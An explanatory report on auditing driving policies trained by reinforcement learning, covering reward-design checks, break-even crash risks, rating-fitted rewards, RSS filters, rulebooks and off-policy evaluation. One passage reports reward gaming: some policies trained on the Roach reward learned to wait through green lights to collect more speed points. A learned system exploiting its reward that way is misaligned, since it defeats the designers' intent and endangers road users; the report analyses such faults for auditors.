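An auditor can examine a reward function before anyone trains a policy on it, usually by hand and without a simulator. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) set out a method for doing this in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. They collected 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten closely.

### Eight checks

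Knox and colleagues look for eight faults in a reward. Any of the first four means the reward is flawed, while the last four are warnings that it may be.

1. The formula rewards a manner of driving, such as keeping to the middle of the lane, instead of the results of driving.
2. It ranks two trips in the opposite order from the one nearly everybody would choose.
3. It makes driving worthwhile at too high a chance of a crash.
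4. A trained policy has found a loophole in it.
5. It leaves out something that matters.
6. It counts the same thing twice.
7. The designers adjusted it until the trained policy looked right.
8. The designers have not fully described the task, for example how later rewards are discounted or what ends a run.

Thirteen of the 19 papers had the first fault. CIRL, a driving system from 2018, is one example. Its reward subtracts 100 points for hitting a vehicle or pedestrian and 100 points for overlapping the oncoming lane. In the scene at the start of this report, the car has to enter that lane to give the cyclist room, so CIRL's reward penalizes making room for her at least as heavily as hitting her.

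*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) describes a loophole in the reward of Roach, a popular planner for the CARLA simulator. The reward gives points at every moment for driving at the right speed, which is zero at a red light. Some policies trained on this reward learned to sit through the green light and collect more points when it turned red again.

The last two warnings are about how designers work. All eight research teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had tuned the reward by trial and error. A reward tuned this way suits one training algorithm and one set of scenes, and nobody knows what it will produce elsewhere. Only one of the ten papers gave the full reward, the discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions for ending a run. Knox and colleagues got the missing details by writing to the researchers. An auditor who has only a published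 formula will often have to ask the designers too, and a company may not reply.

### The break-even chance of a crash

The second and third checks compare three trips: one where the car stays parked, one where it drives halfway and crashes, and one where it arrives. Almost anyone would rank arriving first and crashing last. Nine of the ten rewards had enough detail to test, and seven of those nine scored the crash higher than staying parked.

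This usually happens because the car earns points for distance or speed along the way. The reward published with CARLA in 2017 gives one point per metre. As Knox and colleagues describe it, the worst possible collision damage subtracts 0.00002 points, which the car earns back by driving a fiftieth of a millimetre. A collision also ends the run, so the car loses the points it would have earned later. But on a one-kilometre trip, crashing halfway still earns about 500 points more than staying parked.

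For the third check, let *S* be the total reward for arriving, *C* the total for crashing and *I* the total for staying put. A car that sets out and crashes with probability *q* can expect (1 − *q*)*S* + *qC*. This equals *I* when

*q* = (*S* − *I*) / (*S* − *C*).

In an example from Knox and colleagues, arriving is worth 10, crashing −10 and staying put −5. Setting out and staying put have the same average score when the chance of a crash is 15/20, or 75%. At any lower chance, setting out scores better, even if the car crashes on nearly three trips out of four.

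They converted these figures into kilometres per crash and compared them with human drivers. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than their rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. Even under the strictest, a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as that teenager would score as well by driving as by staying parked. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where road standards don't apply.)

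The problem has persisted since these papers were published between 2017 and 2020. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that driving rewards were often badly formulated and followed no common standard, and called for a framework to validate them.

### EthicAR's terminal rewards

Li and Okhrin gave EthicAR 25 points for arriving. It loses 15 points for hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, and 10 for hitting a vehicle. A stationary car gets nothing from the speed and progress terms, so *I* is zero. The break-even chance of a collision is 25/40, or 62.5%, for a pedestrian and 25/35, or 71%, for a vehicle.

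The table compares these figures with those for three other published rewards. One comes from *A Safety-Oriented Self-Learning Algorithm for Autonomous Driving* (2024), and the other two are among the ten that Knox and colleagues examined. The calculation includes only the points for arriving, crashing and waiting until time runs out.

| Reward | Arriving | Crashing | Staying put | Break-even chance of a crash |
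|---|---|---|---|---|
| EthicAR, pedestrian or cyclist | 25 | −15 | 0 | 62.5% |
| EthicAR, vehicle | 25 | −10 | 0 | 71% |
| *A Safety-Oriented Self-Learning Algorithm* | 10 | −5 | 0 | 67% |
| Intersection policy (2018), 20-second limit | 1 | −10 | −1 | 18% |
| Intersection policy (2018), 60-second limit | 1 | −10 | −3 | 36% |
| Behaviour planner (2020) | 100 | −50 | −50 | 100% |

The intersection policy loses 0.01 points every fifth of a second, so its break-even chance depends on how long a run can last. Its designers allowed 60 seconds when something blocked the car's view and 20 seconds otherwise. Waiting out the whole run therefore loses three times as many points when the view is blocked, which doubles the break-even chance where a driver should take the most care. The 2020 planner loses as many points for running out of time as for crashing, so its reward favors taking any chance of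 arriving over waiting until time runs out.

The 62.5% figure for EthicAR leaves out the speed and progress terms, which would raise it. At its desired speed, the car earns at least 0.7 points per step. If each step is the simulator's 0.1-second time step, about two seconds of driving offset the penalty for hitting a pedestrian. A longer trip would then score better than staying parked, even if it were certain to end in such a collision. A small penalty for jerky driving slightly offsets these gains.

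The figure also leaves out the separate limit on risk, which pushes the policy much more strongly in that direction, so 62.5% is not a prediction of how often EthicAR hits people. Even the standard policy, trained on the reward alone, gains nothing by taking a large chance of a crash when a safer way to earn the same 25 points is available. The calculation shows how little protection the terminal rewards would give by themselves. EthicAR keeps away from other people mainly because of the limit, so a developer who loosened it could not count on the reward to replace it.

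The terminal rewards also set trade-offs that don't involve parking. Two collisions with pedestrians carry the same total penalty as three with vehicles. A scrape at walking pace is penalized as heavily as a crash at full speed. The penalty for leaving the road is 15 points, the same as for hitting a pedestrian, so a car that can avoid a pedestrian only by driving onto the verge doesn't reduce its penalty by doing so.

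### Why designers keep the penalties low

If arriving after a one-kilometre trip earns 25 points and staying put earns nothing, the penalty for a crash would have to be about 21 million points to require driving as safe as the American average of 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash. Designers have a practical reason to avoid such a large penalty, because an untrained policy crashes constantly and would learn to stand still instead of learning to drive.

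Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen but don't think it excuses a lenient reward. Designers can begin with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or start with a low penalty and raise it to its proper value as the driving improves. This seems right, and it means an auditor can ask the developer what the penalty was when training ended.

Penalties for waiting cause a related problem. In *Balancing Progress and Safety*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025) describe a case from Knox and colleagues in which an obstacle blocks the car's only route. A human driver would wait until it cleared, but a policy that loses points for every second of delay may score higher by driving into the obstacle, because the collision ends the run and stops the penalties.

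Abouelazm and colleagues designed a new reward partly to prevent this, and they deliberately left out any penalty for running out of time. But their reward also has a term for keeping to a desired speed, and with their settings a stationary car loses 0.125 points per step. The mildest collision loses it 25 points, so after 200 steps a waiting car has lost as much as if it had driven gently into the obstacle. Whether this could affect the policy depends on how much later rewards are discounted and how many steps a run can last. If later rewards shrink by 1% per step, even a car that waits forever loses only 12.5 points, and the fault disappears. An auditor would therefore need the discount as well as the weights to tell whether the reward has this fault.

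### Fitting a reward to ratings

All these rewards contain numbers that an engineer chose. The alternative is to show people pairs of manoeuvres, ask which is better, and fit a reward to their answers. Mbrice, Ali and colleagues at Stony Brook University tried this with crash dilemmas in *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026). Their system takes over when braking can no longer prevent a collision, and either keeps the car on course or swerves left or right.

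A second network, called the reward model, takes in a scene and an action and returns a score, *R*. The researchers fitted it with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning comparisons into scores. It assumes that a rater prefers A to B with probability

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*R*ᴬ − *R*ᴮ))).

If A and B have equal scores, the rater is equally likely to choose either. A one-point lead gives A a 73% chance of being chosen, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The driving policy then learns by reinforcement learning to pick actions with high scores.

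Training a driving policy on a reward fitted to human ratings can turn a slight majority into a fixed rule. If raters prefer action A to action B 60% of the time, the fitted reward for A is about 0.4 points higher. The finished policy always takes the action with the highest estimated value, so it may choose A every time, in which case the 40% of ratings that favored B have no effect on what the car does.

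An auditor can't read off a reward model's penalty for hitting a pedestrian. The comparisons fix only the differences between scores, and these differences are spread over a whole network. But the auditor can look for break-even points, for instance by adding pedestrians on the left until swerving left scores no better than staying on course. Knox and colleagues recommend applying their checks to learned rewards too, because there is no obvious way to judge such a reward without already knowing the right one.

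In the Stony Brook system, the learned score makes up 70% of the total reward, and a basic safety term makes up the other 30%. The researchers capped the learned score at three standard deviations from the mean to keep training stable. As a result, all outcomes bad enough to exceed the cap get the same learned score, however many people they would injure.

### What the Stony Brook policy learned

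Mbrice and colleagues wrote 200 scenarios, described each by 40 numbers, such as the car's speed and how many pedestrians stood in each direction, and kept 40 scenarios for testing. They labelled each scenario according to two moral theories. The utilitarian label is the action that injures the fewest pedestrians, which was swerving left in 100 scenarios, staying on course in 60 and swerving right in 40. The "Kantian" label is always to stay on course. Separately, two raters compared pairs of manoeuvres, and the reward model learned only from their comparisons.

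The policy trained with these ratings matched the utilitarian label in 17 of the 40 test scenarios (42.5%). A policy that ignored the scene and always swerved left would match about half. The trained policy did not swerve left in any of the 200 scenarios, so it could not have matched more than about 50%. Mbrice and colleagues report that in roughly half of the scenarios it sacrificed the car's own side instead of minimising casualties. They conclude that the raters rewarded self-sacrifice and that the policy learned this faithfully.

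They then trained a policy directly on a reward from the simulated environment, without any human feedback, and its accuracy peaked at 90.3% during training. The 42.5% comes from held-out scenarios, so the true gap may be smaller, but the gap is still wide enough to suggest that something went wrong between the raters and the policy.

It is less clear that the raters' values were responsible. The paper's text attributes the result to those values, but the caption to one of its graphs attributes it to a reward model that had overfitted to noise in the ratings. The policy may therefore have learned either what two people believe about sacrifice or accidents in a small set of data.

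Two details count against the first explanation and perhaps favour the second. First, a moral preference for self-sacrifice would not explain swerving right but never left. Second, Mbrice and colleagues describe the utilitarian aim as minimising total casualties, but their labels are based only on pedestrian casualties. Under those labels, hitting a wall to spare a pedestrian is usually correct, so self-sacrifice should often have raised the accuracy. An auditor could test for a moral preference by swapping left and right in every scenario. A policy that had learned one would swap its answers too. It would be simpler to read the two raters' original choices, which would show how often they chose self-sacrifice.

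The Kantian condition doesn't test whether a policy has learned ethics, because the correct answer is the same in all 200 scenarios and a policy can score perfectly without using any information about the scene. Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge this and use the condition only as a control, to show that their training software works. The label is also a crude version of Kantian theory, since it rules out every swerve, including one into an empty lane. The optional Kantian penalty they wrote, which is off by default, applies only when a swerve would injure someone.

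Two raters also can't show much about people in general. Both came from a college community and had no training in these moral theories. Suppose both did favour self-sacrifice. If only 30% of the public shared that view, two people picked at random would still both hold it 9% of the time. Mbrice and colleagues say in their limitations that the result describes only this pair. That is hard to reconcile with their abstract, where they suggest that this kind of training learns ethics "as humans live it".

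### Should ratings decide?

The best argument for ratings is that people can compare two manoeuvres much more easily than they can put a number on either. Most people could watch two ways of passing a cyclist and say which they prefer. Ratings can also reflect details that a formula would miss, such as whether the cyclist is wobbling. And they let people outside the company influence the trade-off, as the Munich survey did more crudely.

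One objection is that people judge these cases inconsistently. Mbrice and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Bonnefon and others, who found that people approve of minimising casualties in general but resist it when they or their families would suffer. Psychologists have also found that people judge harm from an action more harshly than equal harm from doing nothing. A reward model trained on such judgements will tend to reproduce them, and it offers no way to tell a considered view from a bias.

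A more basic objection is that a car should not act on some widely shared preferences. Li and Okhrin mention the Moral Machine experiment, an international survey in which many people favoured sparing younger pedestrians over older ones. A reward model fitted to those answers would learn to weigh people by age, even if the developer had promised to ban this.

Ratings therefore seem better suited to setting trade-off weights in ordinary traffic than to setting ethical constraints. A large and varied group of raters could reasonably help decide how long a car should wait behind a cyclist. A ban on weighing people by age should be written down separately, and the auditor should test the reward model against it by changing only the age of the person in the scene. Despite its weaknesses, the Stony Brook study usefully kept its written labels separate from its ratings, as a developer could also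 do, so anyone could see that the policy did not match the stated principle.

### From the reward to the policy

Checking the reward is a good way to find implied exchange rates and gaps between a stated principle and the training signal, but a poor guide to how a trained policy will drive. Jaeger and colleagues' CaRL policy is an example. Its reward gives up to 100 points for completing a route, and a collision takes off one point and ends the run. Crashing halfway therefore earns 49 points and staying parked earns none, so the reward fails the second check badly.

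Yet on a CARLA benchmark, the policy hit pedestrians at a rate of 0.01, compared with 0.45 for Roach and 0.97 for Think2Drive, another planner trained by reinforcement learning. It also hit vehicles far less often than either. The parked car is a misleading comparison because a car in traffic is seldom limited to driving on or stopping for good, and can usually wait a few seconds and then go.

Suppose CaRL is halfway along its route and a short wait would lose it 5% of the 50 points still to come. If it goes now and crashes, it loses those 50 points and one more. The break-even chance of a crash is 2.5/51, or about 5%, compared with 98% if the only alternative were to stop forever. Five per cent is still far too high for a real road, but the reward strongly favours waiting when a wait loses few points. An auditor should work out the break-even chance for choices the car makes every day, such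 as passing the cyclist now or following her for another ten seconds.

A more careful reward doesn't guarantee a safe policy either. Abouelazm and colleagues added a term that penalises getting too close to other vehicles and obstacles. Averaged over three levels of traffic, collisions at intersections fell from 51% of test runs to 30%, a drop of 21 percentage points that they report as a 21% reduction. Their policy had to work from camera and laser data, while CaRL received exact positions, so the results don't show which reward is better. But a policy that crashes in three runs out of ten is unfit for the road, and that crash rate could not have been calculated from its reward.

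## Learned policies inside written safety limits

The reward and parameters of a learned policy don't show how it will drive, so one proposal is to put a readable safety filter, or shield, between the policy and the car's controls. The filter checks each plan against written limits and blocks any that break them. If the filter works, the auditor only has to understand the filter. Waymo applies the same idea by checking every proposed path onboard the car. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* predicts that practical end-to-end systems will need something similar, since the public evidence for their safety is mostly benchmark scores rather than formal guarantees.

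### Propose, check, replace

Many times a second, the policy proposes an action and a filter tests whether it keeps the car within a safe set, meaning the states from which the car can still avoid breaking a limit. If the action passes, the car carries it out unchanged. Otherwise, the filter substitutes either the nearest action that passes or a prepared fallback, such as braking.

The test has to look ahead because a car can be too close to brake in time before it hits anyone. For example, a car travelling at 15 metres per second can't brake in time for a stationary cyclist five metres ahead.

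*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes a nearest-action filter. It represents each command as two numbers between −1 and 1, one for steering and one, *u*, that runs from full brake to full throttle. Four rules, covering obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights and pedestrians, can each set a ceiling on *u*. A fifth rule limits steering at high speed. The filter then picks the permitted command closest to the policy's own. For example, if the policy proposes *u* = 0.6 and a slight left turn, and the red-light rule sets a ceiling of −0.3, the car brakes at −0.3 and keeps the slight left turn. Nothing in the filter itself is trained, so an engineer can trace every correction to a rule.

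*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) describes two filters that use a fallback. One looks up a safety score for the present state. The other simulates the proposed action followed by a few seconds of the fallback, and rejects the action if the simulation ends badly. Calculating the safe set exactly becomes impractical beyond about six continuous quantities, and the test tasks had more than 40, so the researchers trained networks to supply both the score and the fallback. The learned filter greatly reduced violations but had no formal guarantee. An auditor should therefore first ask whether a person can read the filter, because a filter that is itself a trained network is a second network to examine.

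### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known written limits come from Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance systems. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) present them as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. No car can rule out every crash, since a car boxed in on a motorway can't stop the cars around it from driving into it. RSS is therefore meant to ensure that the automated car never causes a crash.

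The model turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into five rules. A car must not hit another from behind or cut in recklessly. It must not take right of way unless others give it, and it must be careful where visibility is poor. It must also avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another. These rules don't depend on how the policy works, so a developer can impose them on a learned policy from outside.

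The first rule needs a safe following distance. Let *v* be the rear car's speed and *w* the front car's. In the worst case the rule covers, the front car suddenly brakes at a rate *B*. The rear car takes a response time *ρ* to react, may accelerate at a rate *a* during that time, and then brakes at a rate of at least *b* until it stops. The minimum safe distance is

*d* = max(0, *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² / (2*b*) − *w*² / (2*B*)).

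The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes. The third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 m/s, the response time is half a second, the rear car may accelerate at 2 m/s² during that time, and the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The result then depends on how hard the rear car will brake.

| | Rear car brakes at 4 m/s² | Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² |
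|---|---|---|
| Distance before braking | 7.75 m | 7.75 m |
| Rear car's braking distance | 32.0 m | 21.3 m |
| Front car's braking distance | −14.1 m | −14.1 m |
| Minimum safe distance | 25.7 m | 15.0 m |

Changing one parameter shortens the gap by more than ten metres. That parameter now sets the trade-off between caution and traffic flow, and an auditor can inspect it.

When the gap falls below *d*, the rear car must brake at *b* or harder after the response time, until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this never hits the car in front, provided the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than *B*. When several vehicles are nearby, the car works out the limit for each one and obeys the strictest. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a computer-checked proof of the rule for following another car, and a method for turning the verified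 model into code that keeps the proof's guarantee.

### Choosing the parameters

The proof holds only if the parameters match actual road conditions. In the worst case, a car that keeps the 15-metre gap but can brake at only 4 m/s² in the wet would hit the stopped car at about 9 metres per second, or 33 kilometres an hour. Overly cautious parameters also cause problems. If *B* is infinite, the car must treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still. The gap at a braking rate of 4 m/s² then grows to nearly 40 metres, and other drivers will keep moving into it.

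Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set these values, because they determine what each driver may assume about the others. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) makes the related point that the line in RSS between acceptable assertive driving and unacceptable aggressive driving depends on what a society accepts. IAM's *Naturalistic Driving Behavior* describes an Arizona project, whose members include Mobileye, to choose values for safety measures from recordings of American drivers. Recordings of how closely people follow one another can't establish how closely an automated car ought to follow.

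Products labelled "RSS" may also use different formulas. The filter that Patiño Idarraga and colleagues built uses an "RSS-style" distance that leaves out acceleration during the response time. With the numbers above and a braking rate of 4 m/s², it requires 21.6 metres instead of 25.7. This is defensible because the filter also blocks the throttle when an obstacle on the path isn't clearly pulling away, but an auditor would have to read the code to find the difference.

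The parameters matter even more beside a cyclist. RSS treats a situation as dangerous only if two road users are too close both lengthwise and sideways. Its sideways formula, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues state for two cars, assumes that each might drift towards the other during the response time and then correct. Suppose a car and a cyclist travel in parallel, and each responds in half a second and corrects at 1 m/s². If the designers assume that neither accelerates sideways at more than 0.2 m/s² while drifting, the minimum gap is 6 centimetres plus a small fixed margin; if they assume 1 m/s², it is 50 centimetres plus the margin. A company that adopted the first assumption could comply with its own version of RSS while passing every cyclist at arm's length or less.

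For the oncoming vehicle, the formula adds the stopping distances of both vehicles. If the automated car has pulled out to overtake, both vehicles are travelling at 15 m/s, and the assumed braking rates are 4 m/s² for the automated car and 3 m/s² for the oncoming one, the minimum distance is about 90 metres, or three seconds from collision. This is close to the 3.3 seconds that human drivers left in the study cited earlier, and far less than the 8.5 seconds in the CARE-Drive scene. The minimum distance also relies on the oncoming driver to do part of the braking.

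### Rulebooks

RSS defines a boundary but doesn't rank the plans on either side of it, which a rulebook can do. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues developed the method for the automated cars of nuTonomy, where they worked, and described it in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). Each rule is a formula that takes a record of what happened and returns a violation score, with zero for full compliance. The score could be the number of seconds the car spent above the speed limit, or the kinetic energy that a collision transferred to human bodies.

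The designers then give some rules priority over others. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it scores worse, it scores better on some higher rule. When the rules form a single list, this is the ordering a lexicographic controller uses. A rulebook can also leave two rules unranked against each other, in which case some outcomes can't be compared.

Consider three ways of dealing with the cyclist, with invented scores.

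| Path | Shortfall from a 1.5 m gap | Time in the oncoming lane | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squeeze past | 0.5 m | 0 s | 0 s |
| Pull out | 0 m | 4 s | 0 s |
| Stay behind | 0 m | 0 s | 20 s |

If the gap ranks first, the lane second and delay third, staying behind is the best path and squeezing past is the worst. If delay ranks above the lane rule, pulling out is best. If the gap and the lane are unranked against each other but both outrank delay, staying behind is still best, but the rulebook doesn't rank the other two paths against each other.

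The scores depend only on what happened on the road, so an auditor can apply a rulebook to the recorded paths of any planner, including a learned one, without examining its internals. The planner need not have used that rulebook or any other rules.

The order of the rules can make a crash worse. Censi and colleagues simulated two slow vehicles appearing about 12 metres in front of a car travelling at 9.5 metres per second, one of them driving the wrong way in the car's own lane. The car could not stop in time. When all collisions counted equally, it swerved into the opposite lane and hit the other vehicle there, because that path gave it more room to slow down. When avoiding collisions that were the car's own fault took priority, which protects the company from blame, the car stayed in its lane and hit the wrong-way vehicle at a higher speed.

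Censi and colleagues think public regulation should settle the priorities that concern safety and liability. Their production cars used about 15 rules, and they estimated that covering all the traffic rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200.

### Comparing the rankings with people's judgements

In *The Reasonable Crowd*, Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) tested whether a rulebook ranks driving as people do. They showed 65 experienced drivers pairs of simulated videos of a car handling the same situation in two ways, and asked which was more reasonable. The drivers gave 40,560 answers on 1,682 pairs from 92 scenarios. Experts had written the rulebook's 14 rules without seeing these answers.

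The rulebook could rank all but 118 of the pairs, and it matched the crowd's overall preference on 78.9% of the pairs it ranked. The median annotator did only slightly better, matching the crowd 84.1% of the time. A random forest, a statistical model trained on the answers, reached 82.3%, but it rated hitting a pedestrian as better than hitting a vehicle in a case where 29 of 34 people chose the opposite. The rulebook can't produce that error because its top priority is avoiding collisions with vulnerable road users.

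Strict priority caused a different error. In one pair, the car either went far too close to a vehicle on its right or strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road. The close pass ranked above the crossing under the rulebook, because keeping to the correct side took priority. All 14 people who judged the pair preferred the slight crossing. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring small breaches of a higher rule, similar to the margin *ε* in a lexicographic controller.

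Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026), in *ScenicRules*, tried a new rulebook on the same answers and reached 80.9%. When they chose a separate order of priorities for each scenario, agreement rose to about 86%, although they appear to have chosen those orders using the same answers. In one scenario, pedestrians walked up close to the car. The default rulebook wanted the car to swerve away, while most people wanted it to hold its course, since the pedestrians had caused the problem. (Tichakorn Wongpiromsarn co-wrote all three rulebook papers, so this evidence comes from a small circle.)

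The wording of a rule also mattered. Chang and colleagues changed how the software classifies another vehicle as in front of the car or to its side. Agreement with people rose only from 81.0% to 81.6%, but the rule that decided the comparison changed in 251 pairs. For each of those pairs, an auditor who used the rulebook to explain why one path was worse would have given a different reason depending on the wording, and the crowd's answers are almost no help in choosing between the two wordings.

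None of this tests the cyclist case directly. The videos contained no bicycles, the other road users never reacted to the car, and neither rulebook scored delay in these comparisons. The published priorities also conflict. The 2021 rulebook ranks distance from pedestrians on the road above keeping to the correct side, while the default order in ScenicRules puts road rules above distance. If the same priorities applied to a cyclist, the first would favour pulling out to leave more room, and the second would favour staying on the correct side and passing closely. Chang and colleagues stress that the ScenicRules order is only a baseline for users to adapt.

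They also used their rulebook to compare a rule-based planner with a policy trained by reinforcement learning, using a program that searched for scenes where the planners failed. The program gave each run an error value from 0 (no rules broken) to 1 (all rules broken), with higher-priority rules counting for more. In common scenes with vulnerable road users, the learned policy did worse, averaging 0.161 against the rule-based planner's 0.124. In near-accidents reconstructed from Californian collision reports, it did better, averaging 0.105 against 0.265. The results show that an auditor can score a written planner and a learned one on the same scale, and that which one does better can depend on the choice of scenes. The averages aren't failure rates for normal driving, because the search was designed to make both planners fail.

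### Results from filters around learned policies

Filters have prevented many violations in recent experiments. *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) describes a test on a deliberately undertrained policy in four simulated traffic scenarios. The policy averaged between 7.0 and 28.6 collisions per 30-second run without the filter and had none with it. That is an impressive result for a policy that drives so badly, but it comes from only five runs per scenario.

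Patiño Idarraga and colleagues applied their filter to TransFuser v6, a much stronger end-to-end system, and tested it on simulated routes with rare and difficult situations. The success rate rose by 15%. Safety-critical collisions fell by up to 53%, so even in the best case nearly half of them still happened with the written rules in place.

Filters can also slow a car down. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) reports early tests with small racing cars. The most permissive filter gave the fastest laps in familiar conditions, and the most conservative one was safest in unfamiliar conditions. A filter that became stricter as the policy's confidence fell matched the better of the two in each case. This filter is harder to audit in one respect, because its limit depends on a signal from the learned policy.

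*CorrectionPlanner* (2026) trains a planner to correct itself instead of adding written rules. The planner cut collisions by more than 20% in the Waymax simulator but made slightly less progress, because the car often slowed to let others through. In one left turn, however, the car avoided a crash by keeping its speed up, and a filter that could only brake would have made that crash more likely.

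Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, raise a broader objection to filters that judge one action at a time. Blocking a bad action may leave the car in a situation that its policy can't handle, so that the danger returns a moment later. Their method first estimates the states from which the original policy would stay safe indefinitely. It then finds the states outside this set from which a correction could bring the car back. The edited policy is

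πʳ(*s*) = π(*s*) + *g*(*s*)*δ*(*s*),

where *δ* is a trained correction and *g* is a gate, equal to 1 when the car needs the correction and 0 otherwise. With the gate closed, the car drives exactly as before. In 1,708 simulated scenarios from nuPlan, safety incidents fell by 48%, with most of the original driving performance intact. But networks estimate when the gate should open, so the mathematical guarantee applies to an ideal version of the method. The auditor can check that the policy is unchanged while the gate is closed, but can't read the reason it opens.

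These methods all depend on accurate information about where other people are. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' proof covers the car's decisions and assumes that its sensors are right, so they also call for at least two independent systems to detect each object. The filter around TransFuser v6 gets most of its information from the same network that drives the car. If that network misses a cyclist, the policy may drive at her and the filter may lack the information it needs to intervene. A radar channel reduces this danger by detecting solid objects of any kind.

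Both channels consider only objects within a corridor around the car's planned path. The filter narrows this corridor when the policy is steering round something, to avoid blocking legitimate manoeuvres. This is sensible for a parked van, but it also makes the check less strict when the car is passing a cyclist.

### Risk within the limits

A filter can enforce all its limits while the policy distributes the remaining risk unfairly. Suppose the filter blocks any pass closer than one metre. One policy leaves cyclists 1.1 metres, and another leaves them 2 metres when the road allows. The filter never intervenes with either policy, although cyclists are safer with the second. A perfect filter would therefore guarantee that the car respects an ethical constraint, but it would not reveal the policy's trade-off weights.

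A developer could add more written limits, such as a 1.5-metre rule for cyclists or a cap on the total risk to people outside the car. Such limits help wherever people can agree on a minimum. They work less well for choices that depend on circumstances, such as how long to wait before overtaking. A filter with enough rules to settle all of those choices would amount to a hand-written planner. Di and colleagues conclude that automated cars need both control by rules and control by results.

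A more promising reply is to use the filter as evidence. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) describes a drifting car whose filter corrected the policy heavily at first and less as training went on. An auditor could similarly use a log of corrections on the road to measure how often a policy relies on its filter. If the log also recorded the remaining margin each time the filter did nothing, the auditor could distinguish the policy that leaves 1.1 metres from the one that leaves 2 metres, and use a rulebook to rank their recorded passes.

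The filter's corrections need the same examination. Emergency braking for a cyclist protects her but puts the driver behind at some risk. A filter that picks the permitted command that changes the policy's plan least does so without comparing the risks to each person, so its choice may not be the one that puts people at least risk.

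## Estimating a policy's harm from driving logs and test runs

Correction logs and rulebook scores describe past drives. Before a new policy goes on the road, an auditor usually has records from other drivers, such as humans or an older version of the software. Off-policy evaluation uses these records to estimate how the new policy would perform. In *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, Li, Bi and Ding (2026) combine off-policy evaluation with a small number of extra test runs. They tried the method on a driving policy trained by reinforcement learning.

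### Reweighting another driver's record

Suppose, using invented figures, that an auditor has logs of 1,000 times a human driver came up behind a cyclist. The new policy will meet similar cyclists but overtake them far more often.

| Action | Human driver | New policy | Weight | Near misses in the logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | 90% | 50% | 0.56 | 0 |
| Pass with a wide gap | 8% | 30% | 3.75 | 1 |
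| Pass with a narrow gap | 2% | 20% | 10 | 2 |

The human driver had three near misses in 1,000 encounters. The new policy should have more, because it makes ten times as many narrow passes. To correct for this, the auditor multiplies each logged event by a weight,

*w*(*s*, *a*) = *d*(*s*, *a*) / *q*(*s*, *a*),

where *d* is how often the new policy takes action *a* in state *s*, and *q* is how often that combination appears in the data. Each near miss during a narrow pass now counts ten times and the one during a wide pass counts 3.75 times. The estimate for the new policy is about 24 near misses per 1,000 encounters, eight times the human figure.

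Two events supply 20 of those 24. If one of them had gone differently, the estimate would have been about 14. A worse problem is that the estimate treats any manoeuvre the human driver never made as harmless, because the logs contain no such event to multiply. Collecting more logs from the same driver doesn't help. Li and colleagues use the term "audit blind spots" for situations that the new policy often gets into but the logs hardly cover.

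An older form of reweighting gives each drive a single weight. For every step, it divides the new policy's probability of choosing the recorded action by the old driver's, then multiplies these ratios. If the new policy is 10% more likely than the old driver to choose each action in an 80-step drive, the drive's weight is 1.1⁸⁰, or about 2,000. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) describes how such weights make estimates inaccurate on long drives. Li and colleagues use the alternative from that paper, which compares how often the two drivers visit each situation, as in the table.

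### Choosing test runs that fill the gaps

Li and colleagues measure how badly the data cover the new policy's driving with

Ψ = Σ *d*(*s*, *a*)² / *q*(*s*, *a*),

summed over all combinations of state and action. Ψ equals 1 when the data match the policy's own driving exactly. It grows without limit as *q* approaches zero anywhere the policy goes. They prove that, if the estimated weights are accurate enough, the mean squared error of the estimate is at most a constant times Ψ/*n*, where *n* is the number of recorded runs. Halving Ψ therefore lowers this limit on the error as much as doubling the data.

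In the cyclist example, Ψ is 3.40 for the logs alone. Suppose the auditor is limited to 100 test runs. If the new policy drives them, it stays behind in 50, passes widely in 30 and passes narrowly in 20, and Ψ for the combined data falls to 2.29. The lowest possible value, 1.68, requires 40 wide passes, 60 narrow ones and no runs that stay behind. The logs already contain 900 examples of staying behind, so another 50 would add very little.

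On a real road or in a simulator, the auditor can't order 60 narrow passes directly. A car gets alongside a cyclist only by first coming up behind her, and what it does there affects where it can go next. Li and colleagues therefore accept only test plans that satisfy

Σₐ *x*(*s*, *a*) = (1 − *γ*)*d*₀(*s*) + *γ* Σ *x*(*s*′, *a*′) *P*(*s* | *s*′, *a*′)

for every state *s*. Here *x* is the share of test driving spent on each combination, with later steps counting for less. The share of runs that start in *s* is *d*₀(*s*), and *P* is the probability of arriving in *s* from an earlier state and action. The equation requires the time spent in a state to match the runs that begin there plus the arrivals from elsewhere.

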